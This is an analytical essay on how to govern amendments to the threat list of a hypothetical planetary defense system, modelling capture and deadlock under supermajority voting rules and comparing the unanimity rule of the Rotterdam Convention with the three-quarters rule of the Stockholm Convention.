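# Protecting the Power to Amend a Civilizational Defense's Threat List

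## What a threat list is and why the power to change it invites attack

A civilizational defense is a system that protects a whole society or planet by detecting dangerous activity and stopping it. Nobody has built one. Writers on emerging technology have proposed several, mostly against engineered germs or microscopic machines that could copy themselves faster than people could react. Every such proposal needs a *threat list*, a set of descriptions of the activities, agents or objects the system should detect and stop. The list might be a legal schedule, a file of patterns or a few lines of code. The *amending body* consists of the people, states or machines whose approval changes the list.

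An attacker could try to overpower a planetary defense's sensors and weapons, but its builders designed them to win that fight. If the attacker instead deletes the line of the threat list that covers their attack, the hardware still works but does not act against them. Making the list impossible to edit would prevent this, but the defense would then miss any threats people invented after the list was drafted.

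### Active shields

The idea of such a defense owes most to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler expected engineers to build assemblers, machines that put products together atom by atom, and feared the dangerous replicators (self-copying machines) that would follow. He doubted that a worldwide ban could work, because ordinary biochemistry leads to this technology in small steps with no natural stopping point, and the laboratories would be too small for inspectors to find. So he proposed an automated defense, which he called an *active shield* to distinguish it from a fixed wall. Its machines would act somewhat like white blood cells and fight dangerous replicators of every sort.

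Engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would pit threats against defenses inside tiny sealed laboratories to find out what the shield must recognize. With design software a million times faster than human engineers, one year's lead might yield a million years' worth of engineering. Drexler hoped that this would be enough for a shield "against all physically possible threats". That is a lot to hope for, and he granted that nobody could yet describe either the threats or the shields accurately. If he were right, the list would be complete when the shield was switched on and would hardly need amending. But even with a full catalogue of possible replicators, someone would have to mark the harmful ones, and those judgments would depend partly on what people later wanted the replicators for.

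A smaller example in the same book shows why someone might want a list that never changes. Drexler imagined an orbiting defense that fires only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side launches them. It could not support an attack or a blockade of space, no general would command it day to day, and other countries could inspect its design to confirm what it would not do. This is in effect a threat list with one entry, and it reassures both sides only as long as neither can edit that entry. But an attacker who knows the trigger can evade it, say by launching in waves too small to count as massive. The defenders would then want to widen the entry, and a general with worse motives could use the same procedure to change it.

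Drexler's shield had one leading power behind it. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit he helped start, later looked for a version that would not need one. Its *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future* by Duettmann, Miller and Peterson (a book since reissued in simplified form by Duettmann, 2024), describes two traps. In the first, technology spreads until a handful of people can destroy civilization. In the second, a central authority strong enough to prevent this becomes a single point of failure. To avoid both, it proposes a multipolar active shield made up of many separately controlled, "mutually suspicious" components that watch for danger and also watch each other. If one goes rogue, the rest combine against it.

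Monitoring in this scheme runs on encrypted data, and people see nothing unless the data match "pre-agreed criteria". It is modeled on a bomb-sniffing dog, which signals that a bag holds explosives but reveals nothing else about the contents. Cryptographic proofs might show, without exposing the data, that the network applies the agreed criteria.

The Foresight Institute sets out no procedure for agreeing on these criteria or deciding who may revise them, and mutual suspicion does not supply one. Mutual suspicion helps against a component that breaks the rules, but it does nothing against a change in the rules themselves. If the amending body drops a pathogen from the criteria, every honest component will ignore that pathogen, and any component that keeps hunting it will count as the rogue.

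The criteria will have to change, though. The chapter uses philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of technologies as balls that civilization draws from an urn, in which a black ball brings disaster. The Foresight Institute adds that a ball may look gray to some people and silver to others, and may darken with handling until somebody speaks up. It also warns that "the greater the power, the greater the race to capture it", and that even well-meaning officials become targets for extortion. The warning concerns world government, but it applies equally to a committee whose votes direct a planetary defense.

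One episode in the chapter shows that even an elaborate safeguard does little to protect people who do not control its future. William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, worked on ThinThread, a prototype that would decrypt data about a person only after a judge had found probable cause. According to the Foresight Institute, the agency dropped ThinThread and later adopted a system that neither filtered nor encrypted the data, so people lost the protection without anyone having to break the encryption.

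### The autoimmune objection

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised the best-known early objection to active shields in an essay for Wired (2000). He wrote that nothing could prevent Drexler's shield from "developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would have similar problems, and he preferred relinquishment, which means giving up development of the most dangerous technologies.

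The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a first rebuttal the same year (Kurzweil, 2000). He answered the autoimmune point in his *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives, and repeated the answer in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (Kurzweil, 2006). He argued that people do get autoimmune diseases, but nobody would choose to live without an immune system, because they would survive only a few weeks outside strict isolation. He also expected the defense to grow through responses to each new attack, without any grand design, as protection against computer viruses had.

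This answers the claim that the autoimmune risk alone rules out a shield, but it doesn't show how large the risk is or how to keep it small. The biological comparison is also too favorable to shields, because evolution refined immune systems over countless bodies, many of which died from the mistakes, but there is only one biosphere.

The exchange does show that both positions need a list and a way to revise it, though perhaps neither man intended it to. Kurzweil told Congress that it was too early to build specific defenses, because people had only a general idea of what they would be defending against. A defense that starts from a general idea has to add entries to its list as people learn more about the threats. Joy's alternative needs someone to write down which research is off limits, and he concedes in his Wired essay that checking compliance gets harder as forbidden work gets harder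 to tell from legitimate work.

Later advocates of a shield have acknowledged the risk of deliberate misuse as well as accidents. The Lifeboat Foundation promotes NanoShield, a design that Michael Vassar and Robert Freitas wrote for it in 2006, and names three possible side effects: oppression by the shield's owners, a destructive software bug, and hackers who gain control. Only the bug is an autoimmune disease in Joy's sense. The owners or hackers would be misusing a working shield, which they could do by editing its threat list.

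### Nine members and a list of forbidden replicators

In a small example, nine members keep a list of forbidden self-replicating devices for a shield that destroys whatever matches an entry. Any change to the list needs six votes. The first entry is a Foresight Institute guideline that Kurzweil quoted to Congress: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment."

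Replicators that could consume the living world, popularly called "gray goo", may never exist. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* notes that someone would have to design them deliberately and calls it highly uncertain whether they are possible. The example would also work with a list of pathogens.

A *weakening amendment* removes or narrows an entry, or adds an exemption, such as one allowing replicators to be released in the open ocean for pollution control. A *strengthening amendment* adds or widens an entry, for instance to cover devices that copy themselves only inside other people's factories. The terms describe how an amendment changes the list's reach, not whether the change is wise. Deleting "artificial" from the first entry would be a strengthening amendment, but it would require the shield to destroy every bacterium in the soil, which is Joy's autoimmune disaster.

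The members can therefore go wrong in two ways. If they remove a real threat from the list or never add it, the shield will let it pass. If they add or keep an entry for something harmless, the shield will suppress a useful machine or something far more valuable.

The harm the first error could do depends on how fast the threat spreads, which Kurzweil estimated for replicators. The Earth's living matter holds about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and a single replicator perhaps 10⁶, so converting all of it would take about 130 doublings (the essay's figure of 113 is an arithmetic mistake). At 100 seconds per doubling, that is a little over three and a half hours. Since tiny machines travel slowly, he thought the destruction would more likely take weeks to circle the globe. But an attacker could first spread the replicators thinly, using up one carbon atom in every thousand trillion, and then let them multiply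 in place. That second stage would take about 50 doublings, or 90 minutes. No committee could meet, debate and vote in that time, so the entry would have to be on the list already, and it would have to describe replicators that had not yet done any visible harm.

The second error, keeping a harmless entry, is less visible, and members have less to fear from it personally. Drexler observed that regulators draw more criticism when a new drug causes one death than when the absence of a drug causes a thousand, and that they regulate accordingly. The nine members would face the same incentive. If they delete an entry and people die, everyone will know who voted for the deletion, but if they keep a pointless entry for thirty years, most of the people who would have gained from the forbidden device will never know what they missed. Even honest members under no pressure from an adversary would therefore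 tend to let harmless entries pile up.

### Two ways to win

An adversary who has built a forbidden replicator needs a weakening amendment, which could be as inconspicuous as a narrow exemption in technical language. Passing it takes six votes, and the adversary may seek them by *capture*, which is control of an amendment's outcome by a party that the defense exists to restrain. That party can gain control through bribery, infiltration, deception, coercion or packing the amending body with friendly members.

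An adversary who has designed a device that no entry covers has a much easier task, because the shield already ignores the device and the list only has to stay as it is. With six votes required for any change, four refusals are enough. This is a *blockade*, the use of blocking power to keep a needed amendment from passing. A blockade may come from capture, in which an adversary has bought the four members, or from members who have never met an adversary and are holding out for an unrelated concession. The shield misses the new device either way. Raising the requirement from six votes to eight makes the harmful exemption harder to buy, but it also lets two members block a change instead of four. Whether the higher requirement is better depends on how likely each member is to be corrupted or to hold out.

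One of Kurzweil's examples shows how valuable a blockade can be. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had suggested a "broadcast architecture", in which every replicator must fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server and cannot pass them to its copies. Kurzweil imagined an attacker altering the design so that the replicator keeps the instructions and passes them on. Designers respond by limiting the memory to part of the code, and the attacker enlarges the memory. Designers then encrypt the code and make it expire, and the attacker strips out the protection, much as people had done with copy-protected music. Kurzweil concluded that each protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication, and that defenders must stay a step ahead or at most "a quick step behind".

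Suppose the nine members must add each of these countermeasures to the list: first a ban on replicators that store their own instructions, then a limit on memory, then a rule about encryption. Each is a strengthening amendment, and an adversary with four votes can block all further amendments after any one of them. The list would then permanently cover only the dangers of some earlier year. Freezing the list prevents bad edits but doesn't stop anyone who can design around it, so it cannot be the general answer to capture.

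*Rigidity* is the difficulty of passing justified amendments. It affects both additions and removals, and some of it is worth accepting. Drexler wanted the institutions in charge of shields to have "great built-in inertia" in their objectives so that rival powers could have some confidence in them. Rival powers would have no such confidence in a list that six members could quickly rewrite.

### Honest requests to weaken the list

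The members cannot refuse every request for a removal and attend only to additions, because adversaries are not the only ones who ask for removals. Kurzweil, for example, supported the Foresight guideline against replicators that can copy themselves in nature, but in his 2006 essay he argued for two exemptions: self-replicating probes that would explore other planetary systems, and the machines of the planetary immune system itself. Freitas disagreed about the second, arguing that a surveillance network and prepositioned factories, themselves unable to replicate, could produce enough defenders. Kurzweil accepted that for the early stages, but expected that defenders would later have to replicate on the spot to keep up with more varied threats.

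Kurzweil and Freitas both wanted the shield to work, and their disagreement was technical. In the example, it would reach the nine members as a weakening amendment that exempts defensive machines from the first entry. Refusing the amendment would cripple the defense if Kurzweil was right, and might even oblige the shield to destroy its own reinforcements, while granting it would open a needless gap if Freitas was right. A saboteur who wanted cover for a weapon could submit the same text and arguments, so the wording would tell the members little about whether a petitioner was acting in good faith.

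Such requests would be common. In Drexler's plan, anyone may experiment with replicators inside a sealed laboratory, and useful designs reach the outside world after a public safety review. Under a broad ban, each design that matched an entry would need an exemption, so the body would routinely consider weakening amendments. Refusing them all would also harm security. Kurzweil warned that broad prohibitions drive work underground, where the less responsible practitioners end up with the expertise. The amendment procedure has to withstand lying petitioners without treating a request as evidence of a lie, because the people best placed to notice that an entry is wrong will often be the ones who want to build what it forbids.

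## How supermajority thresholds trade capture against deadlock

The nine members in the example need six votes to change their list. The body's founders could have chosen any number from five, a bare majority, to nine, which would give every member a veto. A *threshold* of k of n means at least k of the n members must approve a change. The *blocking minority*, the smallest group that can stop a change, then has n − k + 1 members.

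### Counting captured members

A simple probability model shows how much each extra vote lowers the risk of a harmful amendment and how much it raises the risk of a blockade. Suppose an adversary captures each member with probability p, and success with one member makes success with another neither more nor less likely. Captured members vote as the adversary wants. Honest members never err: they reject every harmful weakening amendment and approve every needed strengthening amendment. A harmful weakening amendment then passes only if the adversary holds at least k members:

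$$P_{\text{pass}} = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}$$

A needed strengthening amendment fails if the adversary holds at least n − k + 1 members:

$$P_{\text{block}} = \sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}$$

Each term is the chance that the adversary holds exactly i members. The binomial coefficient counts the possible groups of i members, and the rest of the term is the probability that the adversary holds one particular group and no other members.

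For nine members and a one-in-ten chance of capturing each, the sums come to:

| Votes required | Members who can block | Harmful weakening passes | Needed strengthening fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.089% | 0.089% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.0064% | 0.83% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.000008% | 22.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.0000001% | 61.3% |

Under the five-vote rule, the two risks are equal because the adversary needs five members either to pass a harmful amendment or to block a needed one. Requiring seven votes makes a harmful amendment about 300 times less likely to pass, but a needed one then fails about one time in nineteen. Under unanimity, the adversary has a one-in-a-billion chance of passing any amendment and a 61% chance of controlling the one member needed to block every change to the list.

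The results are sensitive to p, the probability that the adversary captures each member, and nobody could measure p for a real body. If p is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a harmful amendment passes under the seven-vote rule about 100 times as often (0.03% of the time), and blockades rise from 5.3% to 26%.

The table also covers only a single vote. An adversary who wants an exemption has to win once, but one who wants to block an addition has to win every time the honest members try again. If the adversary had to capture members afresh for each vote, a hundred attempts at an exemption would succeed at least once with probability 8.5% under the five-vote rule and 0.03% under the seven-vote rule. Under the same assumption, a seven-vote body would fail three times running to pass a needed addition with probability 0.015%. These figures favor a high threshold, but captured members may well stay captured,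 and then later tries would go no better than the first. There would also be no time for a second vote against replicators that could do their damage in 90 minutes, as in Kurzweil's estimate.

Independence is the weakest assumption here. One government might appoint four of the members, or one stolen signing system might expose several of them at once, and then the tiny figures in the third column would mean very little. The value of p would also change as the founders adjusted the rule, since an adversary spends more on votes that matter more. *A Capture Theory of Committees* models an outsider who tries to sway members, and predicts that the best committee is larger when the outsider can use threats as well as bribes. A threat that works costs the outsider nothing, because it never has to be carried out.

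### Weighing the two risks

The table shows the tradeoffs of each threshold but not which one to choose. The standard framework for choosing comes from *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine a person choosing a voting rule for a group before knowing what the group will vote on, and plot two cost curves against the number of members who must agree.

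One curve shows *external costs*, the harm the person expects from decisions that others make against their interest. It is highest when any single member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this with a town where any resident may order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense, so everyone does. The curve falls as more members must agree, and it reaches zero at unanimity, because the person can then veto anything that would hurt them.

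The other curve shows *decision-making costs*, the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises slowly at first, then very steeply near unanimity, because dissenting members become harder to replace. Under a six-of-nine rule, if one member demands too much for a vote, the others can usually find another member to take their place. Under nine of nine they can't, so each member can try to extract the whole benefit of the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock expect the rewards to go to whoever is most stubborn. They also count the lost value of agreements that never happen as a decision-making cost. For a threat list, this would be by far the largest part, since it includes the harm from every pathogen or weapon that the members failed to add.

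The best threshold is the one at which the sum of the two curves is lowest. Buchanan and Tullock grant in a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision-making costs mattered. A simple majority would be the natural choice only if one of the curves had a sharp kink at the halfway point, and they see no reason to expect one. They expect people to want a stricter rule where a decision could do a person severe damage, for instance by taking away property rights, because the external-costs curve then stays high until close to unanimity.

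The capture model makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose that passing a harmful weakening amendment is W times as costly as missing a needed strengthening amendment, and that both come up equally often. Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 helps in the cases where the adversary holds exactly k members, who can no longer pass the harmful amendment. It hurts in the cases where the adversary holds exactly n − k, who can now block the needed one. Dividing the second probability by the first gives

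$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{2k-n}$$

and the higher threshold is better only if W is larger than this. With nine members and p = 0.1, moving from five votes to six makes sense if a harmful weakening is more than 9 times as bad as a missed addition. Moving from six to seven requires a ratio above 729, from seven to eight a ratio above 59,049, and from eight to unanimity a ratio of almost 4.8 million. Founders who think that a wrongful deletion is a hundred times as bad as a missed addition should therefore choose six.

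The case for a high threshold is stronger if the members are easier to corrupt. At p = 0.2, raising the threshold from six votes to seven is worthwhile once the ratio passes 64. But unanimity still requires a ratio above 16,384, which is hard to justify for a threat list, because deleting the entry for a dangerous pathogen leaves the same gap in the defense as failing to add an equally dangerous one. The main reason to treat the deletion as worse is that somebody who pays for a deletion probably already has the pathogen.

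Some of Buchanan and Tullock's assumptions would not hold for a threat-list body. They assume that whoever chooses the voting rule cannot predict which side of future votes they will be on, and so has no reason to prefer a rule that favors one side. They accept that their analysis has little relevance where lasting coalitions are predictable and one of them starts with a clear advantage. The founders of a planetary defense would include states that already know they want to build things the list might forbid and states that know they never will, so each could work out which threshold suited it.

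The claim that unanimity eliminates external costs also depends on everyone affected having a vote. Nine people deciding for several billion can unanimously approve something that harms only those without a vote.

### Honest members who disagree

The analysis so far has assumed that honest members always agree. In practice they would disagree about how much danger justifies listing a threat, and a high threshold can then block changes to the list even without an adversary.

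In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, the political scientist George Tsebelis measures rigidity using a constitution's *core*, the set of provisions that nobody can amend given the voting rule and what the voters currently want. He places seven legislators along a line at points 1 to 7, and each prefers provisions closer to their own point. For a threat list, the line might represent how broad an entry is, with member 1 wanting to forbid very few replicators and member 7 nearly all of them.

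If an amendment needs five of the seven votes, the core runs from point 3 to point 5. An entry at point 3 can't be widened, because members 1, 2 and 3 object and three objections are enough to block an amendment. It can't be narrowed either, because members 3 through 7 object. An entry at 2.5 lies outside the core, because members 3 through 7 want it wider and have the five votes they need. If an amendment needs six votes, two objectors can block it and the core runs from point 2 to point 6. For n members spaced this way and k required votes, the core runs from point n − k + 1 to point k. The nine-member body would have a core from 4 to 6 under its six-vote rule, from 3 to 7 with seven votes, and from 1 to 9 under unanimity, where no entry at any member's position could be amended.

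Tsebelis then moves three of the seven legislators to the right, beyond the end of the old spectrum, and leaves members 1 and 2 where they were. Under the five-vote rule, a provision at point 3 can move at most a short way, to member 3's new position. Under the six-vote rule nothing can change, because any move to the right needs the vote of member 2, who has not moved.

This matters for a threat list, which is supposed to respond to discoveries. Dixon (2011) observes in *Constitutional Amendment Rules* that most commentators think constitutions have amendment rules so that people can correct earlier choices in light of new information. In Tsebelis's example, the new information may have persuaded most of the legislators, but the text changes only as much as the most reluctant member whose vote they need will accept. Kwiek reaches a related result in *Conclave* for committees that must keep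 voting until enough members agree on one of two options. Requiring a supermajority in these committees shifts the power to decide from the median voter to more extreme ones.

Simple majority rule is unstable once an entry can vary in more than one respect, such as which replicators it covers and where it forbids them. In Tsebelis's two-dimensional model, the core under a simple majority is empty, meaning that for any wording, some majority prefers another. The members could go on rewriting the entry forever, and an adversary who controlled the order of proposals might lead them to a very different entry without bribing anyone. Some supermajority requirement is therefore useful even when every member is honest.

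Honest disagreement also makes capture easier. If one of the nine members sincerely opposes every widening of the list, the adversary needs only two of the other eight to block a needed addition under the seven-vote rule. At p = 0.1, the chance of that is 18.7%, up from 5.3%. Similarly, a member who sincerely favors every exemption raises the chance that a harmful weakening passes from 0.0003% to 0.0023%. Tsebelis's core doesn't show who is right, so a frozen entry may be a good one. But it suggests that an adversary should look for the most stubborn honest members first, then capture only the votes still missing.

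### The size of the body and the stakes

*Amending the Constitution* (Dixon and Holden, 2009) models honest disagreement to find out how the best threshold depends on the number of voters. In the model, voters choose a starting policy and a threshold before they know their own preferences. They then learn their preferences, which are assigned at random, and a coalition that meets the threshold can change the policy. A low threshold risks what Dixon and Holden call oppression, in which a majority gains slightly from a change that hurts a minority badly, while a high threshold risks blocking, in which a few people stop a change that would help many.

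Dixon and Holden prove that the best threshold, as a share of the votes, falls as the voting body grows. In a larger body, each voter is less likely to end up in an oppressed minority, and a needed change is more likely to meet enough opposition to block it. A fixed percentage therefore becomes too strict as members are added, an effect they call voting rule inflation. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress to propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states to ratify it. Dixon and Holden assume that these fractions were ideal in 1789 and calculate that the ideal thresholds for 2008 would have been 53% of the House, 59% of the Senate and 62% of the states. They name four proposals since 1973, including the Equal Rights Amendment, that might have passed without the inflation.

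In the capture model, by contrast, a larger body is safer. If the body doubles to eighteen members and the requirement doubles to twelve, the chance that a harmful amendment passes drops from 0.0064% to about one in a hundred million, and the chance of a blockade drops from 0.83% to 0.12%. Corrupting a third of a large group is harder than corrupting a third of a small one, provided the captures are independent. Dixon and Holden leave out this effect because they rule out side payments, so nobody in their model can sell a vote. For a threat-list body, adding members would protect against an adversary with limited reach but also make honest agreement harder to find.

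Dixon and Holden also prove that the best threshold rises with the importance of the issue, reaching unanimity if the issue is important enough. This result is a poor argument for giving every member of a planetary defense a veto, because in their model the voters start from the policy that is best on average. When preferences spread evenly over the line, that policy is the midpoint, so nobody is very far from it, while a change could move the policy to the far end. Cautious voters therefore have reason to keep it. But a threat list written before the invention of some new weapon is not in a safe middle position, and leaving it unchanged may lead to the worst outcome.

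### Commitment with flexibility

Another reason to make a list somewhat hard to change applies even when members are honest and well informed. A developer deciding whether to spend ten years on a forbidden replicator will ask whether the members would still refuse an exemption once the machine existed and investors, patients or whole industries were waiting for it. The members would like to promise today that they will refuse, but with the money already spent and the benefits in reach, an exemption may look sensible. The promise won't deter a developer who foresees this. Economists call this problem dynamic inconsistency and have studied it mostly in central banks, which want people to believe that they will keep inflation low but are later tempted to let it rise.

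The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. *Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility* (Dal Bó, 2006) shows that a committee can do the same job. In its model, a large committee of randomly chosen members votes after seeing what has happened to the economy. A supermajority rule favors the existing policy, so a modest temptation does not gather enough votes to change it, but a large shock persuades even reluctant members. Under certain conditions, some threshold makes the committee behave exactly like Rogoff's ideal banker. On questions where there is no such temptation, the same committee chooses simple majority rule, whereas a tough-minded banker would be tough on those questions too.

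Dal Bó found that the best threshold is higher when the inconsistency is more severe, when members' preferences are more alike and when the economy is less volatile. Similar preferences raise it because the threshold works by handing the decision to a member more conservative than the median, and in a like-minded group it takes a higher threshold to reach such a member. In *Supermajority voting rules* (2002), an earlier version, Dal Bó offered this argument to explain why constitutional reform typically requires a supermajority.

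For the shield, this is perhaps the best argument that a threshold above a bare majority has benefits beyond stopping bribery. It fits the lasting prohibitions better than the rest of the list, because the result on volatility points toward a lower threshold where technology moves quickly. The shield's committee also only loosely resembles Dal Bó's. The designer can predict fairly well how conservative the deciding member will be when the committee is a large random sample, but the shield has only nine members, and governments pick them. Dal Bó's members also all observe the same shock before they vote, whereas evidence about a new weapon might reach one member's intelligence service a year before the other members hear of it.

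### What unanimity does to evidence

Uneven evidence creates a further problem, which is worst under unanimity. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) showed that unanimous juries can have high rates of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty when jurors think about when their votes matter. Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt may reason that if the eleven others have all seen evidence of guilt, the doubt is probably mistaken, and so vote to convict. If the others reason the same way, their votes reveal much less than each juror supposes. This can undermine the common defense of unanimous juries, that twelve agreeing jurors are unlikely to convict an innocent person. Under every other rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes, the chance of a mistake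 shrinks toward zero as the jury grows, but under unanimity it does not.

Their model can be applied to nine honest members deciding whether to delete an entry that is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. Each member has private evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, and each considers the two errors equally bad. If everyone voted as their evidence suggested, a unanimity rule would delete a dangerous entry about once in two million cases but keep a harmless one 87% of the time. In equilibrium, however, members who reason strategically vote for deletion about three-quarters of the time even when their evidence points to danger. The body then deletes 13% of dangerous entries and keeps 37% of harmless ones. Under a five-vote rule, where members do best to follow their evidence, each error occurs about 2% of the time.

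Unanimity performs worse than a six-vote rule even when members are more cautious. If members consider a wrongful deletion nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, under unanimity they delete a dangerous entry in 0.6% of cases and keep a harmless one in 64%. Under a six-vote rule, those rates are 0.3% and 8.6%.

The result depends on members keeping their evidence to themselves. If honest members with the same goals shared all their evidence, they could agree on what it showed and vote together, and the voting rule would hardly matter. Members of a threat-list body could do this with published research, but less well with intelligence their governments would not let them share, or with colleagues who might be lying for an adversary.

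The suspicion of capture also changes what a member should infer from eight votes in favor. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* analyzes this for the Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, which acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict. In the model, the judges usually vote on independent evidence, but there is a small probability that an outside power controls them all and makes them convict regardless of the facts. A single dissent is then a sign that no outside power controlled the court, so a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence of guilt than a vote with one judge against. For nine members who are each right 80% of the time and vote as their evidence suggests, a chance of about 1 in 130,000 that an adversary controls all of them is enough to make a 9–0 vote less convincing than 8–1.

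Copying the Sanhedrin's rule against unanimous verdicts would not help the nine members much. Under a six-vote threshold, an adversary can capture six members and leave three honest ones to dissent, so the vote would not be unanimous. Dewan accepts that the rule does not suit capture through a standing majority. The rule would also obstruct the easiest corrections. If someone had deleted "artificial" from the first entry, so that the shield was about to destroy soil bacteria, nine honest members would all vote to restore the word, and the rule would void their vote.

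## Unanimity and three-quarters voting compared in two chemical treaties

The Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions, two treaties on hazardous chemicals, share a secretariat and hold their meetings together, and each has an expert committee that recommends chemicals for its list. Rotterdam has 167 parties and Stockholm 186, so most countries belong to both. But Rotterdam requires unanimity to list a chemical, so a single party can block a listing, whereas Stockholm's parties can decide by a three-quarters vote when they fail to agree.

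Rotterdam's list, called Annex III, governs trade. When a chemical is on it, each country receives information about the dangers and decides whether to accept imports, and exporting countries must respect that decision. Listing a chemical does not ban it. Stockholm's list covers persistent organic pollutants, which break down slowly, travel long distances and build up in living things. Its parties must stop making and using most of the listed chemicals and restrict the others.

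### What the treaty texts require

Article 22 of the Rotterdam Convention requires consensus for any change to Annex III. Consensus is slightly weaker than a unanimous vote because a party that stays silent does not block a listing, but one open objection is enough to stop it. Parties to the Stockholm Convention must first try for consensus, but as a last resort, three-quarters of those present and voting can adopt an amendment, according to the convention's *Amendments* page. The same rule applies to the annexes that list chemicals.

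The treaties also differ in whom a new entry binds. A Rotterdam listing takes effect for every party on a fixed date. Under the Stockholm Convention, a new entry takes effect after one year, except for parties that reject it and parties that declared in advance that no entry would bind them until they ratified it. The University of Oregon's *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention* lists twenty countries that made this declaration, including China, India and Russia. A Stockholm majority can therefore list a chemical over a country's objection but can't force that country to give it up.

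### One objector under both rules

At the joint meetings of May 2015, India opposed a listing under each treaty. The Stockholm proposal was to list pentachlorophenol, a pesticide and wood preservative. India rejected the expert committee's findings, although it had taken part in the committee's work. In response, Switzerland called for the first vote in the treaty's history. The Guardian Nigeria's *Toxic pesticide globally banned after UN negotiations* reports 94 votes in favor, two against and eight abstentions. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Triple Cops* reports 90 in favor, but either count is well over a three-quarters majority.

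The Rotterdam proposal concerned trichlorfon, another pesticide. India again objected, this time alone, and again challenged the experts, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the 12th Conference of the Parties to the Basel Convention* (2015). Trichlorfon stayed off the list. At the same meeting, Sudan alone blocked the listing of a highly concentrated form of the pesticide fenthion.

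This comparison is probably the clearest evidence that the voting rule matters, because India objected both times, in the same month and with many of the same arguments. It doesn't show that India was wrong about either chemical. However, India had less reason to fight hard under Stockholm, because the entry would not bind it unless India ratified it.

The 2015 meeting also produced an example of the holdout that Buchanan and Tullock predicted under unanimity. Rotterdam's parties were close to a compromise on a procedure for dealing with countries that fail to comply. According to the Council of the European Union, India blocked it with a last-minute request for a $500 million fund that the meeting had never discussed. The European Union was on the other side of the dispute, so its account may be slanted against India.

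### Chrysotile asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the form of asbestos still widely used commercially, mostly in cement roofing and pipes. The World Health Organization recognizes it as a carcinogen. Rotterdam's experts recommended listing it, and in 2006 the parties agreed that it met all the criteria. In 2015, they failed to list it for the fifth meeting in a row because Russia, Ukraine, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe objected. Six parties objected in 2023 and six in 2025. By then, chrysotile had been on the agenda for 20 years, longer than any other chemical the experts had recommended. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 7 May 2025* (2025) describes some of the objecting parties as major producers.

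To assess a chemical for listing, Rotterdam's experts check whether countries in at least two regions have banned or severely restricted it for reasons that meet the treaty's criteria. Producers have long argued that chrysotile is less dangerous than other kinds of asbestos, that workers can handle it safely under proper controls, and that poorer countries need cheap building materials. These arguments are not directly relevant to listing, and an importing country that accepts them can keep buying chrysotile even if it is listed. The Council of the European Union therefore called the objectors' reasons irrelevant under the treaty.

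Producers have a better argument about a listing's effects outside the treaty, and opponents of pesticide listings have made it in more detail. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats every pesticide in Annex III as highly hazardous. Private certification schemes may then refuse crops grown with a listed pesticide, and countries such as Argentina say that this shuts their farmers out of markets. The European Union points to a study of four pesticides that found little or no effect on price or availability. Observers at the 2025 meeting added that the main certification schemes had already classed the disputed pesticides as hazardous without a Rotterdam listing. But a listing would be of little use as a warning if it never deterred buyers, so asbestos producers are probably right to expect some lost sales.

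This is a blockade like the one in the nine-member example. The countries that sell the product already have seats on the amending body, and under consensus any one of them can block an amendment, so nobody had to bribe or infiltrate the body.

Chrysotile was one of seven chemicals that the experts had recommended to the 2023 meeting. The parties listed only one, the pesticide terbufos. Allan, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Summary of the Meetings of the Conferences of the Parties*, counted the objectors to the other six:

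| Chemical | Objecting parties in 2023 | Outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbosulfan | 2 | Listed |
| Fenthion (concentrated form) | 2 | Listed |
| Acetochlor | 5 | Postponed |
| Chrysotile asbestos | 6 | Postponed |
| Iprodione | 6 | Postponed |
| Paraquat (concentrated forms) | 7 | Postponed |

None of these groups could have stopped a listing under a three-quarters rule. With the 132 parties that voted on another question at that meeting, blocking one would have taken 34 objectors. Carbosulfan and fenthion, the two chemicals with the fewest objectors, were listed in 2025, fenthion after ten years on the agenda. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) notes that countries using these two chemicals had blocked them, whereas producer countries were responsible for almost all the remaining blockades. A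 country that uses a chemical may accept its listing once it finds a substitute or sees that it can go on importing. A producer has reason to object for as long as it has the chemical to sell, so proposing the listing again every two years does little good.

### The vote on a second list

Twelve African countries tried to change Rotterdam's amendment article in 2016 and withdrew the proposal in 2019. In 2023, fourteen countries, including original proposers Switzerland and Australia, instead proposed a second list, Annex VIII, for chemicals that the experts had recommended but the parties could not agree to put in Annex III. According to the sponsors' brochure (Rotterdam Convention, 2023), only countries that ratified the change would take part, and three-quarters of them could add a chemical.

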